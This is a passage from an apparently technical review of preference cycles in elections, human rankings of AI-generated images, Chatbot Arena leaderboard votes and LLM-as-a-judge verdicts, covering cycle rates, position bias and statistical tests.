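Cycles may be more common in less formal votes. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 online polls. At most, the other 26.4% had a cycle at the top, since a tie can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, and ties are common when few people vote.

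### How shared structure prevents cycles

Political preferences are far from random. If voters place parties on a line from left to right and prefer those closer to their own position, their preferences are single-peaked. No voter then ranks the middle of any three parties last, which prevents a cycle.

If nobody ranks the middle party, M, last, majority preferences among the parties L, M and R cannot form a cycle. A cycle in one direction requires L to beat M, M to beat R and R to beat L. Everyone who prefers L to M must have the ranking LMR, because the other rankings with L above M put M last. If L beats M, a majority has the ranking LMR, so L also beats R and there is no cycle. The same argument with L and R exchanged rules out a cycle in the opposite direction.

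Real voters fit this pattern only approximately. Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe the ratings in almost half of the elections, and two in another third. Classical theory predicts that a Condorcet winner is unlikely with more than one dimension unless voters are arranged with near-perfect symmetry. The surveys show that a looser pattern is enough for a Condorcet winner in practice. In this pattern, centrist parties are ranked last less often than the parties on either side, and people generally give lower ratings to parties further from their own position.

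The 2017 Dutch election shows how this structure can prevent a cycle even when the contests are close. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. Such small margins look easy to reverse by chance, but to create a cycle, a new sample would have to reverse both while leaving D66 ahead of the Greens.

Only respondents who ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last could help reverse both D66's lead over the VVD and the VVD's lead over the Greens, and there were only 50 of them. A sample with a few more conservatives would put the VVD ahead of D66, but it would also increase the VVD's lead over the Greens, so the order would change without forming a cycle. About 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over these three parties. Close results therefore suggest a risk of cycles only if people's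 rankings lack such a pattern.

AI responses may lack a common scale like the left-right line in politics. Most voters know the handful of parties in an election and can place them on that line, but two chatbot answers might differ in accuracy, length, tone and formatting, and annotators may weigh these differently. Responses sampled from one model can also be very similar, which makes near-ties more likely. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 79.4% of 107 prompts had more than one response that at least two of three annotators found acceptable. This doesn't show which acceptable response people prefer, but it suggests that there is often no obvious winner.

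Other features of AI responses should make cycles less likely than in politics. If one answer to a factual question is correct and another is wrong, almost everyone who notices will prefer the correct one. Shared standards like accuracy can produce a consistent ranking even when annotators have very different tastes. Elections are therefore weak evidence that cycles are either common or rare for AI outputs, and having several people rank the same outputs is a better test.

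### Designers ranking AI-made images

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test with graphic designs. The researchers divided ten professional designers into two panels of five. Each prompt asked for a design such as a poster, logo or social media graphic, and four image models (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each produced one. The designers did not know which model had made which image.

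One panel judged overall preference and four aesthetic criteria. The other judged overall preference and three aspects of how faithfully the image followed the description. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts, making 720 in all. For every prompt, each designer on the panel compared all six pairs of images, and the researchers converted the choices into a ranking.

Zhu and colleagues then checked whether the panel's majority preferences formed a cycle. As a benchmark, they simulated five designers ranking four images at random and found a cycle 21.1% of the time.

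| Panel | Criterion | Prompts with a cycle, out of 80 | Cycle rate | Significantly below 21.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Overall preference | 12 | 15.0% | No |
| Aesthetics | Mood and tone | 10 | 12.5% | No |
| Aesthetics | Visual hierarchy | 7 | 8.7% | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| Aesthetics | Colour harmony | 11 | 13.8% | No |
| Aesthetics | Typography | 6 | 7.5% | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Descriptions | Overall preference | 12 | 15.0% | No |
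| Descriptions | Colour accuracy | 9 | 11.3% | Yes (p = 0.028) |
| Descriptions | Spatial accuracy | 12 | 15.0% | No |
| Descriptions | Typography | 5 | 6.2% | Yes (p = 0.0005) |

Across all nine criteria, 84 of the 720 prompts (11.7%) produced a cycle. Random rankings would have produced about 152, so the designers' preferences clearly had something in common. The differences between criteria are less certain, since a count of 12 out of 80 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 24%. A strict correction for multiple comparisons across the nine tests would leave only the two typography results significant. Neither rate for overall preference, the kind of judgement that developers usually collect to train chatbots, was significantly below the random rate.

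A "cycle" here means any cyclic triple among the four images, even when the fourth image beats all three and is therefore a Condorcet winner. When five people rank four options at random, there is no Condorcet winner 13.9% of the time, as shown earlier. So in about a third of the random cases with a cycle, one image still beats all the others. Zhu and colleagues do not report this share for the real designers, so 11.7% is an upper limit on how often the panels had no best image.

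Zhu and colleagues also calculated cycle rates for three existing datasets, repeatedly drawing four items and five people to match the size of their own panels.

| Data | What people judged | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 test set | Images from its four best-rated models | 6.0% |
| Sushi | Ten kinds of sushi | 10.7% |
| MovieLens | The 100 most-rated films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | Four arbitrary options | 21.1% |

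The designers' overall rate is closest to the one for sushi. HPSv2, in which ten annotators judged AI-generated images for each of 400 prompts, has the lowest rate and the highest agreement between raters. But agreement does not fully determine how often cycles occur, since people agreed more about films than about sushi and their film rankings still formed more cycles. This could be partly because MovieLens users rate films from 1 to 5, so many films receive the same rating and their order depends on how the researchers break ties.

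Zhu and colleagues conclude from the low cycle rates that the designers did not belong to factions with conflicting tastes. The low rates are evidence against three factions arranged as in Condorcet's example, but they can't rule out two opposed factions, which produce no cycles. If three designers share one ranking and two hold its reverse, the majority agrees with the three on every pair. The average correlation between two designers' rankings is better evidence against such a split, because it was between 0.10 and 0.22 for every criterion and would be −0.2 in the three-to-two split.

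A panel of five is also weak evidence of what designers in general prefer. The panels decided 47% of all pairs by three votes to two. If 60% of all designers would prefer one image to another, a randomly chosen panel of five will favour the other image 32% of the time. With more designers, some of the 84 cycles would probably disappear and new ones might appear. Researchers would need larger panels or a bootstrap like Barbaro and Kurella's to estimate how many cycles reflect real disagreement in the profession.

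Finally, converting pairwise choices into rankings can hide individual intransitivity. Zhu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each designer's six choices and ranked the images by the fitted scores, a method that produces an order even when the choices are cyclic. They report that the released data contain no individual cycles. If so, the conversion lost nothing. But designers would be very unlikely to make six separate choices about each of 3,600 sets of images without a single inconsistency. According to the description of the interface, designers continued "until their ranking was settled", so the procedure may have led them to remove inconsistencies.

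### When one person's choices form a cycle

Researchers still model studies of individual intransitivity on Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment. In one set of lotteries listed in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. The average winnings rise from $1.46 to $1.83 because the better chances more than make up for the smaller prizes.

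People often change their answer when they see the same pair again, so researchers need a definition of intransitivity that allows for varying choices. The dispute over Tversky's results is partly about which definition to use. Under weak stochastic transitivity, a person who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time must also choose A over C at least half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues' reanalysis instead uses a mixture model, in which a person can switch between consistent rankings.

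As Song and colleagues note, passing one test does not imply passing the other. The professor in the earlier example, whose choices of meeting place form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, fails the first test but passes the second. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time passes the first test but fails the second, because the win rates for "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" add up to 220%, above the limit of 200% for any mixture of rankings.

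Choices like the professor's are still a problem for AI developers, because tallying them produces a cycle. The mixture model explains these choices without assuming that the person has a cyclic preference, but a single score still can't fit them. Splitting the data helps only if researchers can observe what changes the person's ranking. If the changes are unpredictable, the cycle will remain no matter how many choices researchers collect from that person.

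Individual intransitivity produces a majority cycle only if many people are intransitive in the same direction. Annotators who are intransitive in opposite directions cancel each other out. Suppose that a quarter of annotators always choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and that the others are evenly divided on every pair. Then 62.5% of all annotators choose A over B, 62.5% choose B over C and 62.5% choose C over A, so the majorities form a cycle. But if more than two thirds of the other annotators prefer A to C, A beats C and the cycle disappears.

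Ranyard and colleagues found intransitive preferences in roughly a quarter of participants, but their experiments were designed to provoke intransitivity, so the share among ordinary annotators is probably lower. Annotators also differ in which qualities they notice. Individual intransitivity is therefore unlikely to produce many majority cycles by itself, although it could change the result of a close comparison.

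### Missing counts for text responses

Researchers have collected millions of human judgements about text, but many of the datasets cannot show a cycle for any one prompt. Some, such as Nvidia's HelpSteer2, have only two responses per prompt. Others use a procedure that makes cycles impossible. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to 300,000 questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. For those sites, the dataset treats one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and received a higher score. Because scores put all the comments on a question in order, these comparisons cannot form a cycle, even if readers' preferences do.

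Two well-known datasets that record varied opinions, PRISM and Community Alignment, do not appear to come with published cycle counts. In PRISM, participants held their own conversations with chatbots, so different people seldom judged the same responses. Community Alignment is better suited to counting cycles. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked responses by their own preferences and values. They began with prompts the researchers had written in advance, so it should be possible to compare different people's rankings of the same responses. Because one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, any cycles in the group's preferences must come from disagreement between people.

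Experiments with the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help a group find common ground, could provide another count. As *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains, each member of a group ranks the same four AI-written statements, and a voting rule that can handle cycles selects the winner. Because the members may disagree about politics, their rankings would show directly how often a group has no preferred statement, and whether the left-right structure that prevents cycles among parties also prevents them among texts written to appeal to both sides.

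## What leaderboard votes show about cycles among models

Leaderboards collect far more human judgements than panels of designers can, but they compare whole models instead of single outputs. Researchers have found a small cyclic component and a few majority cycles in the votes released by Chatbot Arena (now Arena). One model beats all the others, and the cycles occur below it, among models with similar results. Some of these cycles may be noise.

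### Why the source of a cycle is hard to trace

Vote totals alone cannot show whether a cycle comes from differences in taste, from pooling over prompts or from noise, and on Arena the individual votes help little either. In the test with designers, the same five people judged all six pairs of images for each prompt. On Arena, most votes have their own prompt and pair of answers, and the next vote usually comes from someone else. So if three models form a cycle, the votes on the three pairs come mostly from different people, who asked the models about different things.

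The mix of visitors can also decide whether a cycle appears at all. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an invented example with two groups of users. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each with a margin of 0.6 (an 80% win rate). Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by that margin. If English speakers cast a share α of the votes on every pair, the pooled margin of model 1 over model 3 is

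0.6α − 0.6(1 − α) = 0.6(2α − 1).

The pooled votes give a consistent ranking if English speakers cast more than half of them, and a cycle if they cast fewer than half. A change in the share of votes from English speakers could therefore make a cycle appear or disappear on a leaderboard, even if no one changed their mind.

### Testing 15,001 votes for a cyclic component

Xing tested whether Arena's votes differ from what a single score per model would predict by more than chance would explain. The public dataset contains 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Xing removed ties (31% of the total) and every pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest group of models that the remaining pairs connected. This left 32 models and 15,001 votes, which cover only 74 of the 496 possible pairs, at about 200 votes per pair.

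For 32 models, 31 score gaps determine every prediction. The 74 observed win rates can therefore differ from the predictions in 74 − 31 = 43 independent ways, and noise alone will cause some difference. To find out how much, Xing fitted the Bradley-Terry model and simulated new votes from it, keeping the number of votes for each pair the same. Over 2,000 simulations, the cyclic component averaged 2.5% of the squared log-odds and exceeded 3.5% in only one simulation in 20. In the real votes it was 4.2% (p = 0.008).

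A likelihood-ratio test gave a similar result. Its statistic measures how much worse the scores fit than a separate win rate for each pair would. If the scores were right, the statistic would average about 43, one for each independent way to depart from them. For the real votes it was 70.6. The excess gives an estimate of the information that the scores lose per vote:

(70.6 − 43) / (2 × 15,001 × ln 2) ≈ 0.0013 bits.

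For a pair with a win rate near 50%, this loss corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate. The standard error from 200 votes is 3.5 points, so Xing could detect the misfit only by combining evidence from all the pairs. Detecting a two-point error on a single pair would take more than 2,000 votes.

Errors of two points can reverse only close results, so any majority cycles from a cyclic component this small should mainly be among models with almost equal scores.

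The result holds if the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008) instead of 100. It depends more on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, as Arena does, the excess was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06), and it weakened further when the test also included pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that ties are mostly uninformative and dilute the signal. But some ties must mean that two answers are equally good, and discarding them exaggerates the differences between models. The evidence for a cyclic component in Arena's votes is therefore moderate.

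Xing also split the votes by type of prompt.

| Prompts | Cyclic share | Average share from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Coding | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Creative | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Mathematical | No excess | – |

The excess is larger for coding, where answers are hard to evaluate, which fits Xing's theory of unequal attention. However, the coding result could easily be chance (p = 0.088), and mathematical answers can be hard to check too. Splitting the votes by prompt type also roughly tests whether pooling over tasks causes the misfit. If it did, the excess should shrink within a single type, but for coding it grew. There are too few votes per type for either pattern to be reliable.

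### A cycle that depends on two votes

Lanctot and colleagues looked for majority cycles directly, in 33,000 conversations with 20 models that Arena's operators released in July 2023. GPT-4 beat all 19 other models. Much further down, three small open models formed a cycle:

| Winner | Loser | Lead in votes |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4-Raven-14B | chatglm-6b | 20 |
| chatglm-6b | gpt4all-13b-snoozy | 2 |
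| gpt4all-13b-snoozy | RWKV-4-Raven-14B | 2 |

Three of the voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried ranked gpt4all-13b-snoozy above RWKV-4-Raven-14B, and RWKV-4-Raven-14B above chatglm-6b. Those rankings alone don't show that there was a cycle among the three models.

A two-vote lead is consistent with an even split, however many people voted, so two of the three results in this cycle could easily have gone the other way.

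The full table of leads shows four cycles among the nine lowest-ranked models, and all four include chatglm-6b's win over gpt4all-13b-snoozy. That was gpt4all-13b-snoozy's only loss among the nine. It beat the other seven models, four of which beat chatglm-6b and so complete a cycle. If two people who voted for chatglm-6b over gpt4all-13b-snoozy had chosen the other answer, all four cycles would have disappeared.

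The 11 higher-ranked models beat all nine of these, and their head-to-head win totals rule out any cycle among the 11. So only four of the 1,140 possible triples among the 20 models were cyclic, compared with about 285 expected if coin flips had decided every pair. The votes clearly contain a nearly consistent ranking, and noise alone could produce the few exceptions.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports the same cycle and finds that GPT-4 beats every other model selected for the study. But it apparently uses the same votes, so it does not independently confirm the cycle.

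### Newer votes have cycles below a clear winner

Gharat and colleagues were designing a method for finding the best model at the lowest cost. The method works only if there is a Condorcet winner, so they checked for one in four newer sets of Arena results, including only models with published prices. The models named in three of the sets, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out around early 2025. The fourth set covers image-generation models, which are anonymous.

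| Task | Condorcet winner | Example of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 4 Maverick | None |
| Questions about images | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Web search | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | None |
| Image generation | A | B beats D, which beats C, which beats B |

The same pattern appeared in video comparisons from another source, the research group TIGER-Lab, where three models formed a cycle below a Condorcet winner. TIGER-Lab's image comparisons had a Condorcet winner and no cycle.

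Arena's image-generation results contain a small cycle of this kind. B beats D in 52% of their comparisons, D beats C in 52%, and C beats B in 51%. A is outside the cycle and wins between 60% and 74% of its comparisons with each of the seven other models. Applying the least-squares method described earlier to the published win rates gives a cyclic share of about 1.3% for the whole table.

The cycle could also be noise. A pair of models needs about 2,400 votes before the usual 95% interval around a 52% win rate excludes an even split, and about 9,600 if the win rate is 51%. Gharat and colleagues take the recorded win rates as given, so their results show that cycles occur in the vote totals, but not that the cycles would persist with more votes.

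Selecting models by price also makes a Condorcet winner more likely. Leaving models out can remove the only rival that beats a given model, and a Condorcet winner remains one in any smaller group that includes it. If coin flips decided each pairwise matchup, there would be a Condorcet winner 31% of the time with five models, as in the text results, but only 6% of the time with eight, as in the image-generation results. The image-generation result is therefore better evidence of a real leader.

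Khalaf and colleagues analysed recent public data from Arena without selecting models by price. They used a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over models that no other model or mixture beats on average. When they pooled all the votes, the lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means that no other model beat it in the recorded votes. This result is slightly weaker than being a Condorcet winner, because the method counts two models that were never compared as evenly split.

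Even without a cycle, direct results can conflict with Bradley-Terry scores, because the scores rank models by average win rate when every pair meets equally often. In each of the four Arena tables, Gharat and colleagues found a model that beats another head to head without having a higher average win rate. For example, DeepSeek R1 beats DeepSeek V3, but V3's average against the five text models is at least as high. All their Arena examples involve models below the winner.

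### Are votes inside apps more consistent?

People visit Arena to compare chatbots, and they can ask anything. In *Inclusion Arena*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) instead collected votes from people who were already using Joyland, an app for conversations with fictional characters, or T-Box, an app that provides AI agents for everyday tasks. Users occasionally see two or three answers from unnamed models and choose the best. By July 2025, Wang and colleagues had 501,003 usable comparisons of 49 models from 46,611 users.

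Wang and colleagues compared votes from Inclusion Arena, their own leaderboard, with votes from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the disc model described earlier to pairs of AI models with more than 2,000 comparisons. The disc model reduces to ordinary scores if every AI model has the same consistency, v. The values of v were close to 1 on Inclusion Arena and more spread out on Chatbot Arena. Wang and colleagues conclude that their own data are more transitive, so a single score per model describes them better.

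The evidence for this is weak. Wang and colleagues run Inclusion Arena themselves, and they compared two plots by eye without testing whether the difference exceeded noise. A difference in consistency also does not imply cycles, because the disc model still gives a ranking if every v is positive. The plots suggest that a single score fits Arena's votes less well, which agrees with Xing's result, but they do not suggest that Arena has more majority cycles.

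If the difference is real, the mix of tasks could explain it. One of Inclusion Arena's two apps supplied 98% of its comparisons, so its conversations were probably more alike than Arena's. Models with different strengths are less likely to form a cycle when the votes pool fewer kinds of task. The votes could then be more consistent even if users of both sites had the same preferences.

Inclusion Arena's method of choosing opponents could also hide some cycles. The site first compares a new model with the one in the middle of the ranking. If the new model wins, its next opponent comes from the middle of the upper half, and if it loses, from the middle of the lower half. The halving continues until fewer than three candidates remain or the win rate is close to 50%. After that, the site mostly pairs the model with models that have similar scores. A model that loses to the middle model but could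 beat several leaders would start in the lower half and might rarely meet those leaders. Cycles among neighbouring models would still be visible, because those models meet often.

Wang and colleagues found in simulations that pairing models with similar scores can give accurate ratings with fewer votes. In the main simulation, they generated votes from the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out majority cycles. In a second simulation, they drew on 1,093,875 real votes from Chatbot Arena, but they judged the ratings by how closely they matched the scores fitted to all those votes. Both simulations therefore test how well the method recovers a single set of scores, not whether it would reveal a cycle.

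### Preferences that reverse between languages

Pooling can hide disagreements that matter more to users than a small cycle. Khalaf and colleagues grouped Arena's votes by the language of the prompt, the only information about voters in the data. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would have opposite majorities. For the five most disputed pairs, this happened 42% to 47% of the time. The English group usually differed from groups such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. For example, Claude Opus 4 Thinking is stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the non-English groups favour Gemini 2.0 Flash much more.

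These percentages do not by themselves show that speakers of different languages want different things, and they do not describe a typical pair. If two models were equally good in every language and chance decided each group's majority, two groups would disagree half the time. Choosing the five most disputed pairs also favours pairs that are close or have few votes in some languages.

A test on held-out votes is better evidence. Khalaf and colleagues used 80% of the votes to choose mixtures of models that would protect the language group with the lowest win rate, then measured the results on the other 20%. The mixtures also raised the win rates of the worst-served groups on these votes, while modestly lowering those of the best-served groups. Differences that were only noise would not have carried over to the held-out votes.

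A reversal between languages can contribute to a cycle when the votes are pooled, even if every group has a consistent ranking, as in the invented example with English and Spanish speakers. In the real data, no model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pooled votes, but the mixture that best protects the worst-served group divides its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Someone who writes prompts in Polish would learn more from the Polish votes than from knowing that the pooled votes have a winner.

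### Close races at the top

Cycles are one of several reasons to distrust the order of closely ranked models, and probably not the most important. The top two models on Arena in early September 2026 were only two points apart, and sampling error alone could reverse their order, as could a different treatment of ties or a different mix of languages. Voters could also manipulate the ranking. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can recognise an unnamed model from its answers and change its rank substantially with hundreds of strategic votes.

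A real cycle among three leading models would persist with more votes, unlike one caused by sampling error. Xing's estimate suggests that the majorities in such a cycle would be narrow, so whichever model was chosen, only slightly more than half of voters would prefer the model that beats it.

The public votes give little information about whether the current leading models form a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues studied conversations from 2023, Xing does not date the 57,477 comparisons, and the newest data in these analyses cover models from 2025. In several of these datasets, the best model had a clear lead. The leading image generator, for example, won at least 60% of its comparisons with every rival, so it would remain the Condorcet winner even if each win rate fell by several points.

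When the leaders are nearly tied, a shift of two points can decide which of them wins a direct comparison, so the small cyclic component that Xing measured could be enough to leave no Condorcet winner. The lack of cycles among the top models in older data is weak evidence that there are none on a leaderboard whose first two models are two points apart. To settle the question, Arena would need to publish direct results among its top few models, with thousands of votes for each pair.

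## Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges that stand in for people

Language models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so several benchmarks show a language model a prompt and two answers and ask which is better. Developers also use reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which trains chatbots on such verdicts. These AI judges produce cycles too, usually in a few per cent of triples, and researchers disagree about whether the cycles are errors.

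Cycles in an AI judge's verdicts are easier to investigate than cycles in Arena's votes, because each Arena vote usually comes from a different person with a different prompt. Researchers can ask one AI judge about every pair of answers to the same prompt, as often as they like and in either order. A cycle that disappears when they repeat the questions was noise, and one that disappears when they average over both orders came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

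### Counting cycles with and without ties

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 20 models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 prompts. For all 190 pairs of models, GPT-4-Turbo judged the two answers to every prompt twice in each order, giving about 612,000 verdicts. Each verdict was a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the judge's probabilities of naming each answer. The researchers averaged the four verdicts for each pair of answers.

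Averages between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as ties. Three comparisons that can each be a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible combinations, and 14 of them fit no consistent ranking. Only two of the 14 are cycles. The others involve ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. The rates of inconsistency are much lower without the tie rule, when only cycles count.

| Three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
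|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One clearly best, two similar | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two similar, one clearly worst | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three similar | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo formed the most cycles when the three models were similar. Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is less consistent, but that conclusion depends on counting ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose largely by position, so averaging over both orders left many of its preferences close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then determined whether the average fell above or below 0.5. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never forms a cycle, so a low cycle rate does not show that a judge is good.

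Individual prompts produced cycles, but when Xu and colleagues averaged over all 805 prompts, none of the 1,140 triples of models formed one. When they used only one verdict per prompt, with the answers in random order, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. This cycle disappeared when they used all four verdicts, so it probably came from noise or position bias.

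### Rankings that depend on the baseline model

AlpacaEval normally compares every model with a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the models by their win rates against it. For 20 models, this takes 19 pairings instead of 190. But if the win rates form a cycle, the choice of baseline can decide which model comes first. In the running example, each model comes first under one of the three baselines.

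| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 70% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 45% | A, B, C |
| C | 30% | 55% | 50% | B, C, A |

The choice of baseline can change the ranking even without a cycle. In Xing's example, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, but B beats C 88% of the time, so B ranks first when C is the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models on average. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since win rates over 805 prompts have a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points and many models had similar win rates.

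Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. To test this, they compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same models. The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' ranks, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 190 pairs, that is a drop from 17 disagreements with Arena to 13.

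Both of those rankings corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Without that correction, the standard AlpacaEval ranking disagreed with Arena on 35 pairs, and the round-robin ranking on 30. The correction therefore improved agreement with people more than the round robin did, and the bias it corrects need not cause any cycles.

A round robin also takes more comparisons, because each new model has to be compared with all the others. Xu and colleagues instead match a new model with opponents of similar strength, which takes about five pairings instead of 20 and agrees with Arena nearly as well. With either method, the ranking still depends on the choice of opponents, and adding or removing near-copies can reorder the other models, as explained earlier.

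### How much position bias explains

Nearly all the inconsistencies among the three similar models involved position bias. For 217 of the 805 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. Only one of these prompts produced an inconsistency (counting ties), compared with 67 of the other 588. However, when answers are close in quality, the judge is more likely both to change its verdict with the order and to be inconsistent, so these numbers probably overstate the effect of position bias.

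Using both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing one order at random. The reduction was smallest for the three similar models.

Reducing position bias can make cycles more common, so position bias is not their only cause. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before choosing, the number of prompts unaffected by order rose from 217 to 301. But inconsistencies also rose, from 68 to 153, and cycles alone from 23 to 47. The researchers suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are close. Giving it a checklist of criteria reduced the inconsistencies only from 68 to 64.

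### Cycle rates for other judges

Other studies give rates for more judges, but they count different things. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses, and counted every case in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used RewardBench 2, which has one good response and three worse ones for most prompts, and counted the prompts with any cycle among the four. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) asked three small models which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients to see first. It reports a consistency score, which can be converted into the share of triples that form cycles.

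| Study | Judge | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Inconsistent cases | 10.8% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Inconsistent cases | 7.6% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompts with a cycle among four responses | 8.2% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Prompts with a cycle among four responses | 5.0% |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Cyclic triples of people | 1.8% to 5.2% |

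Each set of four responses contains four triples. If there are no ties, a set with a cycle has one or two cyclic triples, so GPT-5.2's rate of 5.0% of sets corresponds to 1.3% to 2.5% of triples. This is similar to GPT-4-Turbo's rate on AlpacaEval and far below the 25% expected from coin flips. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and none of these studies covers the current leading models.

The instructions matter as much as the choice of judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four differently worded sets of instructions, and its cycle rate ranged from 2.3% to 6.7%. The instructions that produced the fewest cycles told the judge to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt. They also produced the lowest accuracy, 76.8%, compared with 85.7% for the instructions that produced the most cycles.

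Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as they increased the number of people compared. This result does not count against the Bradley-Terry model, because they drew their smaller groups at random from the full set, and random subsets have the same expected share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever causes the cycles. They contrast their result with a version of the model in which the share falls quickly as the group grows, but that version spaces people evenly along a scale that gets longer as more people join.

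Their comparison of judges is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B had the most cycles on three of the four datasets, but its rankings were the most repeatable on all four. If all cycles came from random noise, one would expect the judge with the most cycles to have the least repeatable rankings. The differences in repeatability were sometimes tiny, so this only weakly suggests that some of Qwen's inconsistencies are systematic.

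### Several consistent orderings in one judge

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* attributes such inconsistencies to a mixture of several consistent orderings. The researchers tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives, but not on AI outputs. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

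They first tested whether one score per item plus independent noise could explain the choices. If it could, then whenever A usually beat B and B usually beat C, A's win rate against C would be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. The models' choices broke this rule more often than noise would explain, even within a single wording and order. Choices can break the rule without forming a cycle, as they do in Xing's example.

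The researchers then fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of up to five orderings, selected at random with fixed probabilities. Within an ordering, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, except that some are random guesses. In most cases, this mixture predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ordering. The largest gains were on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

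In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one ordering. One of these was Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas, where the earlier test had rejected a single score with independent noise, so something other than a mixture of orderings must explain that misfit. The researchers acknowledge that noise correlated between comparisons could look like several orderings.

Asking a judge the same questions repeatedly could test the theory more directly. If the judge gave the same three cyclic verdicts every time, regardless of the order in which the options were shown, its win rates around the cycle would add up to 300%, above the 200% limit for any mixture of consistent rankings.

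Not every ordering in a mixture is a reasonable point of view. When judging city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to use one ordering that ranked Denver 41st of 50 cities and two that ranked it third. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. Cycles from such a mixture would persist no matter how often researchers repeated the questions, but they would still be errors.

### Whether to delete the cycles

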